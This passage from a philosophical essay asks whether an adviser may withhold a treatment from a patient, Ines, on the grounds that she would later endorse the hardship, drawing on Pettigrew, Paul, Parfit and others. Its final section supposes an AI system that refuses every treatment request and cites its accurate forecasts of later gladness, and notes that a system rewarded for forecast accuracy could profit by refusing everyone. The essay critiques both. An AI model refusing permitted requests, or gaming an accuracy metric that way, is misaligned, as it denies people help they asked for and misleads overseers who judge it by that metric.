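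This differs greatly from the "as judged by themselves" test. When Ines says she is glad of the two years, she is comparing two lives, but the sum counts only how highly she values the life she has. If we changed the 6 to 20, she would badly regret having refused the treatment, but the totals would be the same. A weight of ¼ on her present self would still favour the ordeal.

That sounds like a mistake, but there are some reasons in its favor. How well a life goes for someone arguably depends on that life and not on the ones she missed. Regret also makes a life worse to live, so a woman who felt it strongly would probably value her life at less than 16, which would lower the total.

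An adviser who wants to use the method therefore needs different evidence. Marek would say he was glad of his recovery, so a survey has to ask former patients how highly they value their present lives. The calculation also has to include the probability of each outcome. A real patient who gives herself Ines's numbers and a weight of ¼ might have a 30 percent chance of coming to value the ordeal at 16 and a 70 percent chance of continuing to value it at 4. Her expected total is then 0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.7, well below 12.

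The table also leaves out Ines's view while she is still on the ward. In her worst month she may rate the whole life at only 2. If her present, ward and recovered selves each get a third of the weight, the ordeal scores about 7.3. She might not rate it so low, but ratings collected only before and after an ordeal omit the person's view while she is suffering.

### Weights that nobody has set

An adviser may not know how much weight Ines gives to each of her selves. Pettigrew suggests looking at what she says, what she has chosen before, and what other people say and choose. Many people seem to give less weight to a future self they don't identify with, so if Ines says that she can't recognise herself in the patients she has met, she probably gives her future self little weight. He points out that governments already need this sort of information, because whether it is legitimate to nudge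 someone to save more for a pension depends partly on how much weight that person gives to their retired self.

In other cases, there may be no weights to find. Pettigrew grants that people often haven't set them. Many savers have never thought about how much they discount the future. If Ines has never considered how much the woman she might become should count, she has local utilities for both lives but no global ones. Friedman's remark that standard decision theory gives no answer when someone has no determinate preferences then applies to Pettigrew's theory as well.

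There can be a fact about which option a person's values favour even if she hasn't settled exactly how to weigh her earlier and later selves. Suppose that everything Ines thinks about herself rules out giving her present self less than half the weight or more than three quarters. The ordeal scores between 7 and 10 across that range, and the treatment scores 12, so her values favour the treatment whichever weight she picks. If the range instead runs from a quarter to a half, the ordeal scores between 10 and 13, and her values don't settle which option is better. The same is true whenever ⅓ lies inside the range, because the two options score equally at that weight.

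Nothing about Ines makes ⅜, the midpoint between a quarter and a half, her weight. Using it gives the ordeal 11.5 and seems to favour the treatment, but whoever does the arithmetic would be choosing the weight.

This problem affects Happy Parent much less. He could leave his weights almost entirely unset and parenthood would still have the higher total, unless the range reached above 97 percent. Ines's numbers are closer together, and people who find a choice about hardship difficult are probably in her position more often than in his.

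Pettigrew also considers someone who hasn't set her weights but would set them in a particular way if she thought about it. The adviser could then rely on that counterfactual. It is more modest than the one about full knowledge, because Ines would need only to reflect, and she could do that before either life begins. But there may still be no single weight she would have set, if she would settle on one after a talk with her sister and on another after a week alone. Whether anyone may steer her while she has no weights is a separate question.

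### Putting two selves on one scale

The sums so far are based on the assumption that 16 means the same for the later Ines as for the earlier one, and nothing guarantees this. A person's values determine the order of her options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not which numbers to use, just as the weather doesn't determine whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of one self's numbers by the same positive amount, or adding the same amount to all of them, gives an equally good description of that self.

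The total, however, depends on the scale. If we give both selves equal weight and multiply the post-ordeal Ines's numbers by 1.25, her 16 becomes 20 and her 6 becomes 7.5. She still prefers the same life by the same proportion, but the ordeal now scores ½ × 4 + ½ × 20 = 12, which ties with the treatment. With any larger multiplier, the ordeal scores higher.

Adding to her numbers does the same. If we add 4 to each, she again values the ordeal at 20. Pettigrew notes that such additions would be harmless if the same selves existed whatever one chose, because every option's total would rise equally. But a choice that changes people also changes which selves will exist. The post-ordeal Ines exists only if Ines goes through the ordeal, so adding to her numbers raises only the ordeal's total. The method therefore needs to fix both the unit and the zero point.

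Pettigrew considers and rejects several ways of comparing the earlier and later selves. In one, the chooser asks whether she would rather be her present self in one life or her future self in another. To answer, she must imagine accurately what it would be like to be the future self. This is hardest in the cases that cause the problem, and Paul thinks it is impossible.

Another proposal is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse tortures. Each new torture becomes the 0 and raises the value of everything above it, so Michael comes to value a lemon ice cream more just by imagining something terrible. This has some bearing on Ines, who will see injuries on the ward that she has never imagined. Pettigrew mentions that acquiring a new worst case might also explain why people who suffer a calamity often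 report about as much well-being soon afterwards as before. He thinks this is plausible for what people report, but much less plausible for how much they value their lives. So an adviser who takes the 16 from a questionnaire may have measured a change in how Ines answers questionnaires.

One could also look for things that the two selves value equally. Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job in conservation, and who would come to value conformity more as a police officer. She may like chocolate ice cream exactly as much as she used to, but local utilities are for whole lives, and every whole life includes a career, which she now values differently. She can truly say only that having chocolate instead of vanilla adds as much to a life as it once did. This fixes the unit for comparing the two selves' utilities but not the zero, just as the Celsius and Kelvin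 scales have units of the same size but different zeros.

His own proposal is to match intervals. He supposes that a later self can compare how much her valuation of a life has changed with a gap she used to see between two lives. For an example with Ines, suppose that before the ordeal she would also have given 18 to never having been injured and −8 to two years of recovery that failed. After the ordeal, she makes two judgments:

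- The life with the ordeal has risen in her estimation by as much as the gap she used to see between it and the failed recovery. That gap was 4 − (−8) = 12, so she now values it at 4 + 12 = 16.
- The life in which she was spared has fallen by as much as the gap she used to see between it and never having been injured. That gap was 18 − 12 = 6, so she now values it at 12 − 6 = 6.

These judgments place two of her present valuations on her old scale. Two points fix both the unit and the zero, which determines where the rest of her present valuations fall on that scale.

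It is a clever solution, and people do say things like "I care about this now as much as I used to care about my work". But it relies on memory, and a woman who has spent two years coming to care less about her career may not remember clearly how much she cared. Ines also can't make the comparison beforehand, because her later self doesn't exist yet, so she would have to rely on former patients' comparisons and hope that she resembles them. Their judgments will also be rough. If they can say only that their new valuations are worth between 1 and 1.5 times the numbers they give, the range includes 1.25, so equal weights yield no ranking.

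The weights and the scale also interact. The table shows how the cut-off moves as the later Ines's valuation of the ordeal changes.

| What the later Ines's valuation is worth on the earlier scale | The ordeal wins if the weight on the earlier self is |
|---|---|
| 12 | never low enough |
| 16 | below ⅓ |
| 20 | below ½ |
| 24 | below ⅗ |

Even if a chooser has decided exactly how much weight to give her earlier and later selves, she can lack an answer because the scale for comparing their preferences is imprecise. She can also lack one if the scale is precise but the weights are not. Sometimes the scale seems imprecise only because of ignorance, since a later self could have made the comparison and nobody asked her. But if the later self couldn't say, even after careful thought, whether her new attachment is worth 16 or 20 points on her old scale, it is doubtful that there is a fact about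 which is right.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul raised the scale as a weakness of the theory in 2022, and research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are hard to make. The entry calls it an open question whether any proposed comparison succeeds, but reports wide agreement that future preferences can't matter without one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likens the problem to dividing resources between people, since both require comparing the values of minds that have no access to one another.

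Pettigrew also concedes that the totals can depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. He proposes describing them in enough detail that adding more wouldn't change any self's valuation. Ines's description would have to include everything she cares about now and everything she would come to care about on the ward. She would need former patients' help to identify the latter.

### Is the later self a third party?

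Paul also objected in 2022 that the theory treats a person's future selves like other people. Someone deciding whether to go through an ordeal is deciding how she will live and who she will become, and she doesn't usually think of herself as dividing something between two claimants. An average of her earlier and later values may also be a set of values that nobody holds.

Pettigrew has a partial reply. On his theory, a chooser has to give a future self some weight because that self is part of the same person, and this reason doesn't apply to strangers. He also remarks that people often react to someone who doesn't save for a pension as though she were selfish or callous, which are criticisms usually made of how people treat others. This makes it less strange to think that one's retired self has a claim. But the retired self wants much the same things as the saver, and the reply is weaker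 when the later self would disown the earlier one's aims.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a harder version by Chan, who applies it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is worth trying to believe in God because eternal happiness outweighs any cost. Chan replies that if faith would turn a nonbeliever into a different person in the sense that matters for self-interest, the believer's happiness does not benefit the nonbeliever. If the ordeal would change Ines in that way, the later self's 16 does not benefit her, her present self gets all the weight, and the ordeal scores 4. Pettigrew would let her give the later self a low weight for this reason, but not zero. The choice of w therefore depends partly on how far the woman after the recovery would still be Ines. If that question has no precise answer, there may be no precise weight either.

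Another worry is that the method averages values that change over time, but the weights can change too. Suppose Ines always gives three quarters of the weight to whichever self is present. Before the ordeal, the ordeal scores 7 and the treatment 12. After the ordeal, she gives three quarters to her new self, and the ordeal scores ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 16 = 13. By the same rule, she would reject the ordeal beforehand and approve of it afterwards.

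Pettigrew answers that someone who chooses for other people has to give them some weight, but doesn't have to consider how they would have assigned the weights, and that the same goes for one's own earlier and later selves. That is a reasonable answer for Ines, who has to decide today with the weights she has now. It is less helpful to somebody judging her choice from outside, who isn't at any particular point in her life. Withholding the treatment would still fail Pettigrew's revised test, since Ines's totals are against the ordeal beforehand.

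The philosopher Briggs proposed a different rule in 2015. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as giving priority to a person's actual preferences over those she merely would have had, but not to her present preferences over her future ones. If Ines has the treatment, her actual preferences before and after all favour being spared the ordeal. She never becomes the woman who would have prized the ward, so that woman's preference is only counterfactual. If Ines goes through the ordeal, her actual preferences conflict, because she wanted the treatment before and is glad of the ordeal later. On this application of the rule, only the treatment gives her a life that all her actual preferences support.

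Counting only a person's actual preferences fits the thought that nobody wrongs her by failing to bring about new desires in her. But which preferences are actual depends on what she chooses, so she can't consult them beforehand. The rule also seems to favour staying the same. If a man refuses every invitation that might change him, his earlier and later preferences will agree perfectly, and it is hard to believe that this alone shows he chose well.

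### How people choose between selves

Pettigrew's theory concerns how people should choose, while Zimmerman and Ullman have modelled how people think about becoming someone else. In their simplest model, which they call the view from nowhen, a chooser compares possible selves and picks the one who would be happiest by that self's own standards. The model has the unwelcome result that the chooser would accept an offer to grind her body to a pulp and build a new, happier person from the matter.

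Their second model also counts the present self's opinion of each future situation. An artist wondering whether to become a lawyer imagines a dinner party with other lawyers. She knows she would enjoy it by then, but the idea bores her now. The overall value of each future situation is (1 − α) times its value to the later self plus α times its value to the present self. This has the same form as Pettigrew's calculation for two selves, with α as the weight on the earlier one.

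They tested the models in online experiments with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined two doors, one leading to five minutes with a fluffy puppy and the other to a five-minute, mildly painful electric shock. On average they rated the puppy at about 70 and the shock at about −65, on a scale from −100 to 100. They could then press an imaginary button before opening a door. The button's effects would last only five minutes.

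| What the button would do | How many pressed it |
|---|---|
| Make the puppy 20 points more pleasant | 71 percent |
| Make the shock more pleasant than the puppy | 31 of 64 |
| Make the person certain that the puppy is behind the left door, whether or not it is | 24 of 64 |

The second button should appeal to anyone who counts only the later self, because that self would enjoy the shock more than she would have enjoyed the puppy. About half of participants refused to press it. Zimmerman and Ullman estimate α at roughly 0.1, which is consistent with their example, where the shock ends up 20 points better than the puppy. If the shock's value rose from −65 to 90, a person would be indifferent when 90 − 155α equals 70, which makes α about 0.13. Since participants split about evenly, this is closer to a typical value than a universal one. Some people may ignore their present tastes, and others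 may refuse to give them up however much they would gain.

The third button changes a belief, and most people refused it. Zimmerman and Ullman suggest that people can imagine holding a false belief but go on using their present beliefs to predict what will happen. This resembles Pettigrew's rule that a chooser averages her values but not her beliefs. It doesn't fully explain the refusals, since by that reasoning people should be indifferent to pressing the button. They may also dislike acquiring a belief without evidence for it.

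In the last experiment, participants imagined a device that could make them more intelligent but less happy, or less intelligent but happier. Of the 107 participants included in the results, 54 chose no change, 30 chose more happiness and 23 chose more intelligence. Compared with those who chose more intelligence, those who chose more happiness thought that losing intelligence would change who they were less. Zimmerman and Ullman therefore add a term to the model that raises or lowers the value of a choice depending on how far the new self is from the old one.

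If Ines had an α of 0.1, the ordeal would score 14.8 and beat the treatment. That would be a poor basis for withholding the treatment. The experiments were imaginary, the changes to people's tastes lasted five minutes, and Zimmerman and Ullman themselves call the results initial explorations. Somebody might happily let a button briefly alter her taste in electric shocks and still give great weight to her present values when the change would last for life. The added term for becoming so different a person could also change the result. If it lowered the ordeal's score by more than 2.8 points, the treatment would win even with an α of 0.1, and only Ines could tell the adviser whether it would.

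## What to do when there is no fact about what a person wants

An adviser may do everything right and still have no basis for a decision. Suppose there is no fact about which life Ines would want if she fully knew both, and she has never settled how much the woman she might become should count. The adviser can't wait for an answer, because Ines is going through the recovery for as long as the treatment isn't given.

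### Following her request

The simplest course is to give Ines the treatment because she asked for it. If different versions of an informed Ines would disagree about the ordeal, it isn't true that she would want it if she knew more, so an adviser can't refuse her the treatment for that reason. Her request is still a reason to treat her, and nobody doubts what she is asking for.

This argument depends on the disagreement. Suppose a man asks a colleague to pass him a glass that he thinks contains water, and she knows it contains bleach. She should refuse. Like Ines, he is asking in ignorance, but every version of him who knew what was in the glass would want her to refuse. So ignorance can defeat a request when the missing knowledge would turn the person against it.

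The adviser could correctly point out that it isn't true that an informed Ines would want the treatment either, but giving her the treatment doesn't depend on that claim. A competent patient's request needs only ordinary information behind it. *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (2025), a commentary on Villiger's work, discusses his argument that consent to a transformative treatment can be valid even though the patient can't fully anticipate what it will do to her. If that kind of ignorance invalidated consent, it would presumably invalidate refusal too, and nobody could validly accept or decline any treatment that might change them.

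The argument removes only one reason for refusing Ines. The dose might be the last on the ward and another patient might need it more, or the treatment might be dangerous. An adviser with a reason like this should state it and not present it as a claim about what she would want.

### The young Russian and his wife

A deeper objection is that Ines's request may not have any special authority just because she is making it now. In ten years, the woman who made it will be one of her past selves.

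Parfit's (1984) story of a young Russian socialist, in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates this objection. In case he loses his ideals, the young man signs a document that will automatically give the land he inherits to the peasants. Only his wife's consent can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. In middle age, having lost his ideals, he asks. Parfit thinks she might plausibly believe that he can't release her from the promise, and that doing as he asks would betray the young man she married.

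If she is right to refuse, the latest request doesn't always take priority. The adviser might then refuse Ines's current request out of loyalty to the Ines who would be glad of the two years.

But the wife made a promise to a man who existed. The Ines who would be glad of the ordeal has asked for nothing, and she will exist only if the adviser withholds the treatment. The story is also about protecting someone's existing values from later ones. Ines's present values are the ones at risk, so if the story bears on her at all, it seems to favor the treatment.

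Parfit also observes that most people think someone of sound mind can always release others from a commitment to him, whatever the commitment says. On this view, if a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The exceptions are when something clouds the person's judgment, such as addiction, extreme pain or stress, or extraordinary temptation. The husband is thinking clearly, so his wife can refuse him only by regarding him as, in some sense, not the man she made her promise to.

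Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this way of thinking also undermines the young man's plan. If the two selves are separate enough that the later one can't release the wife, then the earlier one can't commit the later one either, and had no right to sign away land that the later one would inherit. The middle-aged husband has also kept many of his memories, traits and projects, so he should keep some power to release her. And if his change of ideals is like a death, she is now his widow rather than his wife, and the document requires his wife's consent.

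Beck's objection is convincing, and it leaves the present self with modest authority. Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* that a person has practical reasons to regard herself as the same agent as the one who will occupy her body later, even if no deep fact makes them the same. Ines's present self has authority for similarly practical reasons. Her present values needn't be wiser than her later ones, but a decision about her life has to be made now, and only her present self can make it.

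That authority can have limits. If Ines had made the adviser promise last year never to give her the treatment, however much she begged, the adviser would face a conflict between that promise and her request now. On the common view, she could still release the adviser from the promise as long as pain hadn't clouded her judgment. Without such a promise, the adviser has no comparable reason to refuse her.

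### Choosing to find out

Paul's own solution, which she calls revelation, is for the person to decide based on whether they want to discover what the experience is like. Ines can know whether she wants this even though she can't know what the two years would be like. McQueen's article *Choosing to be changed* quotes Paul's advice on having a child: "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become". Someone who would rather not find out who they would become can rationally decline.

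This is attractive when there is no fact about Ines's informed preference, because she can answer Paul's question today without a forecast or a set of weights. But the answer may not matter enough. Kauppinen argues that learning you hate being a parent has some value, but that the harm of being a parent who hates it far outweighs that value. He adds that Paul has told him she doesn't fully endorse the claim that discovery alone can justify a major choice.

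The two years would be hard for Ines whatever she discovered. In the invented numbers used earlier, her present self values being spared at 12 and the ordeal at 4. If she didn't count discovery in those values, it would have to be worth more than 8 points to change her preference. If she did, she has already judged that it isn't worth the hardship.

The adviser can still ask Ines whether she has thought about it, since some patients probably haven't, but can't use revelation as a reason to withhold the treatment. On this approach, a choice is rational because the chooser wants to discover something, but Ines would be discovering who she becomes because someone else wanted her to.

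### Making a commitment

In *Transformative Choices* (2015), Chang doubts that experiences nobody can know about beforehand are common, or that they pose much difficulty for theories of rational choice. She is more interested in choices that themselves change people, before the choices have any consequences. For example, a Hollywood plastic surgeon who decides to give up her wealth and volunteer in a war zone may become a different person in making that decision.

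On Chang's view, a person who commits herself to an option creates a reason to choose it. If this power were unlimited, a man could give himself a reason to jump off a cliff simply by choosing to, and a gangster could give himself a reason to shoot his enemy in the knees. Chang answers that the power is constrained. In her wider work, commitments create such reasons only when the reasons a person already has leave the matter open.

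That makes her view well suited to a tie. If Ines's other reasons don't decide between the two lives, she can commit to getting back to work, or to getting through the recovery unaided, and so gain a reason she didn't have before. She would be settling a question that her informed preference left open, not finding out what an informed Ines would have wanted.

The adviser can't make this commitment for her, and shouldn't demand one as a condition of treatment. Many injured people are too tired to commit to much, and a plain request is enough.

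Chang also remarks that whether an event transforms someone may depend on whether they chose it. Military training might change a conscript in ways that it wouldn't change a volunteer. So if most of the former patients in a survey had turned down the treatment, their gladness is weak evidence for a forecast about a patient whose adviser withheld the treatment.

### What her life already asks of her

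McQueen thinks Paul's approach leaves out a person's practical identity, which consists of her values, commitments, relationships and social roles. These give her reasons that don't depend on imagining how anything will feel. Someone who values friendship will miss a football match to sit with a friend whose mother has died, and doesn't have to compare how the two evenings would feel first. In McQueen's main example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can't know what it would be like or how it would change her. But if she values being a doctor and wants to help people in need, she has a good reason to go.

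The approach also helps when a choice affects other people. Julia can explain her reasons to her family in terms they might accept, whereas "I wanted to see who I would become" might not satisfy them.

For Ines, the approach probably favors the treatment, because she cares most about her work and colleagues or clients may be relying on her. But if she had promised to help run a support group for people going through the recovery, or had long regarded facing hard things as part of who she is, her commitments might support both options. They might also not apply to an injury she never expected. Even if they clearly favored the recovery, they would give the adviser a reason to remind her of them, not to enforce them, just as a friend may tell Julia that going to Syria is what she has always stood for but may not force her to go.

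Kauppinen suggests that some goods don't depend on how life feels, including achievement, friendship, the use of one's rational capacities, and meaning in life. He thinks major choices should be "story-regarding", which roughly means that a person should ask how an option would continue her successful pursuit of something valuable, building on her past efforts and fitting her commitments. A couple might have a child as the next stage of their relationship, while someone else might remain childless to serve a cause.

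This helps because Ines can judge some of these goods without knowing what the two years are like. She can see that returning to work would continue something she has built. The friendships on the ward would be good too, even if she can't yet imagine them, but the test of building on past efforts seems to favor returning to work.

Getting through the harder recovery might be an achievement, but that doesn't justify refusing Ines an easier one. An achievement usually gets its place in someone's story from an aim she has, and Ines's aim is to recover. An adviser who refused her the easier way would be imposing a hardship on her and then praising her for enduring it.

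### Falling back on her welfare

If preferences can't settle the matter, perhaps the adviser should do what is best for Ines. Paul and Sunstein think that welfare criteria might resolve cases in which people would be content either way, but they acknowledge serious questions about incommensurability, where no common scale measures both goods.

One way to test for this is to improve one option slightly. Suppose neither the life with the recovery nor the life with the treatment seems better than the other. If they were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. So imagine that the recovery takes a week less. If the life with the recovery still isn't better, the two lives weren't equally good. They are good in such different ways that a week doesn't change how they compare.

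In such a case, it isn't true that the recovery would be better for Ines, just as it isn't true that she would want it. An adviser therefore can't avoid the problem by appealing to her welfare instead of her preferences.

Incommensurability has limits, however. A patient who valued what the recovery brought might well be better off with it if it took an afternoon, but almost nobody would be if it took twenty years. An adviser who considers welfare can also find harms that a patient's preferences don't reflect. The recovery would leave Marek caring about very little. He would be glad of it afterward, but an adviser who looked at how his life would go could see that the treatment was better for him.

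Ines's case lies between these extremes. If Kauppinen is right that people end up about equally happy whichever path they take, the main difference in happiness between her two lives is the two hard years, which favors the treatment. The recovery would give her friendships and other things she would come to value on the ward, but she would miss her work, so nothing here clearly favors the recovery.

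The result also depends on what welfare is. If it consists in getting what one prefers, the adviser must again choose between the patient's earlier and later preferences. If it consists in having certain goods whether or not one wants them, the adviser has to defend the choice of goods to a patient who may disagree. Appealing to welfare is more useful for deciding what to recommend to someone who can't make up her mind, or who says "you choose", than for overruling someone who has asked for help.

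### Keeping the treatment available

As a compromise, Ines could start the recovery and have the treatment whenever she asked for it. She and the adviser could review the decision every few months. Starting with the recovery is attractive because she can abandon it, whereas the treatment can't be undone once it has spared her the two years.

The sums from the previous section give some idea of what this is worth. The real patient had a 30 percent chance of an ordeal worth 13 and a 70 percent chance of one worth 4. Suppose that after three months she would know which outcome she was heading for and could then switch.

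| What the patient does | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Has the treatment now | 12 |
| Goes through the whole recovery, whatever happens | 0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.7 |
| Tries three months at a cost of 1 point, then switches if it is going badly | 0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 11 = 11.6 |

Being able to switch removes most of the risk, but the patient would still do slightly better to have the treatment now. The trial is the better choice only if the three months reduce its total by less than about 0.43 points. If her chance of coming to prize the recovery were 60 percent, the trial would total 12.2, slightly more than the treatment.

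These figures probably make the trial look better than it is. Three months may be long enough for her to experience the worst of the recovery but too short to show what she would come to value. The treatment may also work only if she has it early.

Another problem with staging is that a slightly different person decides at each review. If the recovery gradually changes what Ines cares about, she might agree to continue every time and end up somewhere she would have refused to go at the start. This isn't necessarily bad, since people change jobs, cities and religions in much the same way. But her agreement after a year would not show that she had been wrong to ask for the treatment on the first day.

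She might foresee this and say, "If I tell you in six months that I'd rather stay on the ward, give me the treatment anyway." The adviser would then be in the position of the Russian's wife, but with less excuse for holding to her earlier instruction, because carrying it out would mean treating a competent woman against her will.

Pain creates the opposite difficulty. Suppose that Ines begs for the treatment in the worst month. If she never asked to be held to an earlier instruction, her pain is mainly a reason to help her, not to make her wait. Parfit's exceptions for judgment clouded by extreme pain explain why someone may hold a person to such an instruction, as Odysseus had his crew keep him tied to the mast. If Ines wants protection against a bad week, she can arrange it beforehand, for example by asking the adviser to wait two days and ask her again.

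So staging is a good offer to a patient who is unsure, but not a good way to deal with one who has asked for the treatment. She may accept staging, but an adviser who insists on "just three months first" is withholding the treatment for three months.

### Steering someone who has not made up her mind

An adviser could try to influence Ines's choice, which would be milder than withholding the treatment. Pettigrew asks whether it is legitimate to steer people who haven't settled how much weight to give their earlier and later selves. Such people may be especially easy to steer. In the experiments he cites, people with no strong preference tended to choose whatever they encountered first, so the order in which the adviser describes the two options could determine Ines's choice.

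His answer depends on what kind of paternalist the adviser is. Ends paternalists sometimes steer people toward ends they think are better than the ones those people have. Means paternalists want only to help people get what they already want. When someone hasn't yet settled on what she wants, means paternalists disagree about whether an outsider may choose an end for her.

| Kind of paternalist | If she has set her weights | If she hasn't, but would set them one way | If there is no one way she would set them |
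|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides people's ends | May sometimes steer her against them | May sometimes steer her against them | May sometimes steer her |
| Serves only ends people already have | May steer her in line with them | May not steer her | May not steer her |
| Also serves ends people would set | May steer her in line with them | May steer her in line with them | May not steer her |
| Fills in any end that people have left unset | May steer her in line with them | May steer her either way | May steer her either way |

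Pettigrew rejects the position in the last row because he thinks a government overreaches its power when it shapes what its citizens want, just as it would if it made schools teach one party's propaganda. He does not rely on the objection that people's ends are not fully their own if the government steered them into parenthood. Families, friends and the media shape everyone's ends too, so many liberals ask only that people endorse their ends after reflecting on how they acquired them, and the new parent does.

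He suggests that the same goes for any actor with great power over someone's life, which seems to include an adviser who controls the only treatment. This explains why a friend may enthuse to Ines about the ward in a way that her adviser shouldn't.

Pettigrew is more sympathetic to steering someone toward ends that she would set for herself. The evidence of what she would set will usually be statistical, showing how people with her characteristics set their weights when they think about it. He answers the objection that this treats her as the product of her characteristics by pointing out that we can predict that nearly everybody will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain without denying that they choose freely. That seems right, but few real choices are so one-sided. He accepts that the adviser needs strong evidence that, both before and after the nudge, she would set her weights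 in a way that favored it.

If there is no single way Ines would set her weights, that evidence can't exist. Among the positions in the table, only the first and last would then allow the adviser to steer her. The adviser also can't describe the options without putting one of them first. The best remedy is probably to go through them twice, in opposite orders, and to ask her how much she thinks her later self should count before telling her which option her answer favors.

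An adviser may also disagree with Ines about what is rational, and may think it foolish of her to give her future self so little weight. If somebody has misled her about the arguments, the adviser may correct that. If she knows the arguments and still disagrees, Pettigrew thinks the adviser should respect her view.

### A right to find out for oneself

Some philosophers think that people facing transformative choices have a special right to be left alone. In *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy*, Akhlaghi asks when anyone may try to stop another person from making such a choice. In one of his examples, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid city job to become a schoolteacher, and his best friend Shireen is thinking of trying to stop him.

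Akhlaghi rejects the view that Shireen may interfere if the change would be bad for Siavash, if stopping him is in his interests, or if staying in his job has the higher expected value. He argues that in many such cases nobody can know beforehand how the change will turn out, and that even if they could, it would be arbitrary to favor the interests of the present Siavash over those of the future one, or the other way round. He proposes instead that Siavash has a right to revelatory autonomy, a right to decide for himself whether to discover who he will become by making a transformative choice.

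The right belongs to the person who faces the choice now, so Akhlaghi doesn't need to weigh that person against a later self. He bases the right on the value of self-making, which is having some part in becoming who one is. Other people therefore have a duty not to interfere, though other considerations can outweigh it. For example, someone who wants to find out who he would become by going on a killing spree has no claim to be left alone to do it. The duty is stronger when a choice is more likely to change a person's core values, so it protects the choice to go to university more than the choice to eat a first cheeseburger.

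Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as a possible form of interference, along with force, coercion and manipulation. An argument can interfere if it comes too early or too forcefully for the person to think for himself. It can also interfere if the speaker claims to know what the experience would be like for him, so "You'll be glad of it, I've seen hundreds of patients" could easily be interference. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, Akhlaghi grants that giving advice someone has asked for, such as factual information, can be permissible. So if Ines wants to know, the adviser may tell her how many patients like her were glad of the recovery.

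Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reject the right. They argue that Akhlaghi's account handles the problem of what people can know no better than the answers he dismisses. One can see why, since Shireen can't judge how strong the right is without some idea of how much teaching would change Siavash, and she may need to know how badly he would be harmed to judge whether something outweighs it. The earlier replies to Paul about learning from other people's reports can also be made against Akhlaghi's claim that nobody can know these things beforehand.

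They also argue that many transformative choices can't fall under the right, while many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone would. The second objection seems especially strong. If self-making is what matters, people presumably make themselves partly through small decisions about what to read and whom to spend time with, so it is odd to need a special right for the large ones.

But they agree with Akhlaghi that interfering in other people's transformative choices, even by reasoning with them, is justified much less often than people assume. An adviser can accept this without believing in a new right.

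### Whether withholding help is interference

Neither article directly covers an adviser who withholds the treatment. Both are about when it is permissible to prevent someone from making a transformative choice, but Ines is trying to avoid the transformation. Akhlaghi also limits his discussion to experiences people choose, which would exclude the two years if the adviser imposed them.

His reasons also apply beyond the question he asks. If what matters is that people decide for themselves whether to discover who they will become, deciding this for Ines seems just as bad as preventing Siavash from teaching. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald's more modest point extends in the same way. If it is seldom justified to argue someone out of a change she wants, it can hardly be easy to justify putting her through one she has asked to avoid.

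In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) explicitly defends the missing claim, that people have a right to affirm who they have been by declining to make a transformative choice. For example, Samuel is seventeen and has enough credits to skip his last year of school and go straight to university. Silver thinks his parents would wrong him by forcing him to go, even if it would make him happier in the end. The right isn't absolute, and Silver suggests that criminals and bullies may forfeit it, but Ines doesn't seem to have done anything to lose it.

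Silver's idea of compulsion is also broad. If two people meet on a footpath and one steps decisively to the right, the other has to move too, though no one has used force. Similarly, no one drags Ines to the ward, but without the treatment she has nowhere else to go.

One might still object that the injury compels Ines while her adviser only fails to rescue her, and that a right not to be compelled isn't automatically a right to be given things. This objection is sound for a doctor in another country who has the treatment but has never heard of her. It is much weaker for her own adviser, who has the treatment available and whose job is to help her.

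The adviser's reason for withholding the dose also matters. A librarian who can't lend a book because someone else has borrowed it isn't interfering with what a reader learns, but one who hides it because she thinks the reader will be a better person without it is, even though the reader leaves without the book either way. Similarly, an adviser who gives the last dose to a sicker patient is deciding how to use the dose. If the adviser instead withholds it so that Ines will go through the two years and come out caring about different things, the adviser is deciding who Ines will be, which she didn't ask for.

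## When an AI predicts that people will endorse a difficulty it leaves in place

Suppose the adviser is an AI system that handles requests for the treatment at a large hospital. From the records of thousands of former patients, it predicts that people like Ines will be glad they went through the two years. A hundred such people ask for the treatment, and the system refuses them all. When an auditor interviews them after they recover, 95 are glad they went through the two years, as the system predicted.

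A second hospital runs the same system with one setting changed, so that it grants all hundred requests and predicts that the patients will be glad to have been spared. Again, 95 of them are glad.

| What the system does with 100 requests | What it forecasts | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses all of them | The patients will be glad of the ordeal | 95 |
| Grants all of them | The patients will be glad to have been spared | 95 |
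| Tosses a coin for each one | Each patient will be glad of whatever the coin decided | About 95 |

A system that decides by coin flip uses no information about the patients, yet it scores as well as the other two, because most of these patients come to approve of whatever happens to them. So the 95 percent can't be a reason for refusing the treatment. It measures how well the system forecasts the effects of its decision, and a system could forecast them perfectly without having any good reason for the decision.

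When this system refuses Ines the treatment, the refusal causes her to live through the years that give her the preference it predicted. A weather forecast, by contrast, doesn't make rain more likely. If the system had granted her request, that preference would never have existed. This can happen without anyone cheating, and each of the 95 forecasts is true.

Scoring a system on its accuracy can make matters worse. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, discuss software that picks which films or posts to show people. Such software can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable. Suppose that forecasts about refused patients are correct 97 times in 100 and forecasts about treated patients 93 times in 100. A system rewarded for correct forecasts would then do best by refusing everyone,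 even though the extra accuracy wouldn't help the patients.

### The branch nobody sees

Figures for both branches are informative when they differ. If 95 in 100 patients who went through the ordeal at a hospital were glad of it, but only 40 in 100 of those spared it were glad to have been spared and the other 60 wished they had not been, patients should be told this before they choose. An auditor who saw only the first figure couldn't tell that hospital from the one in the table.

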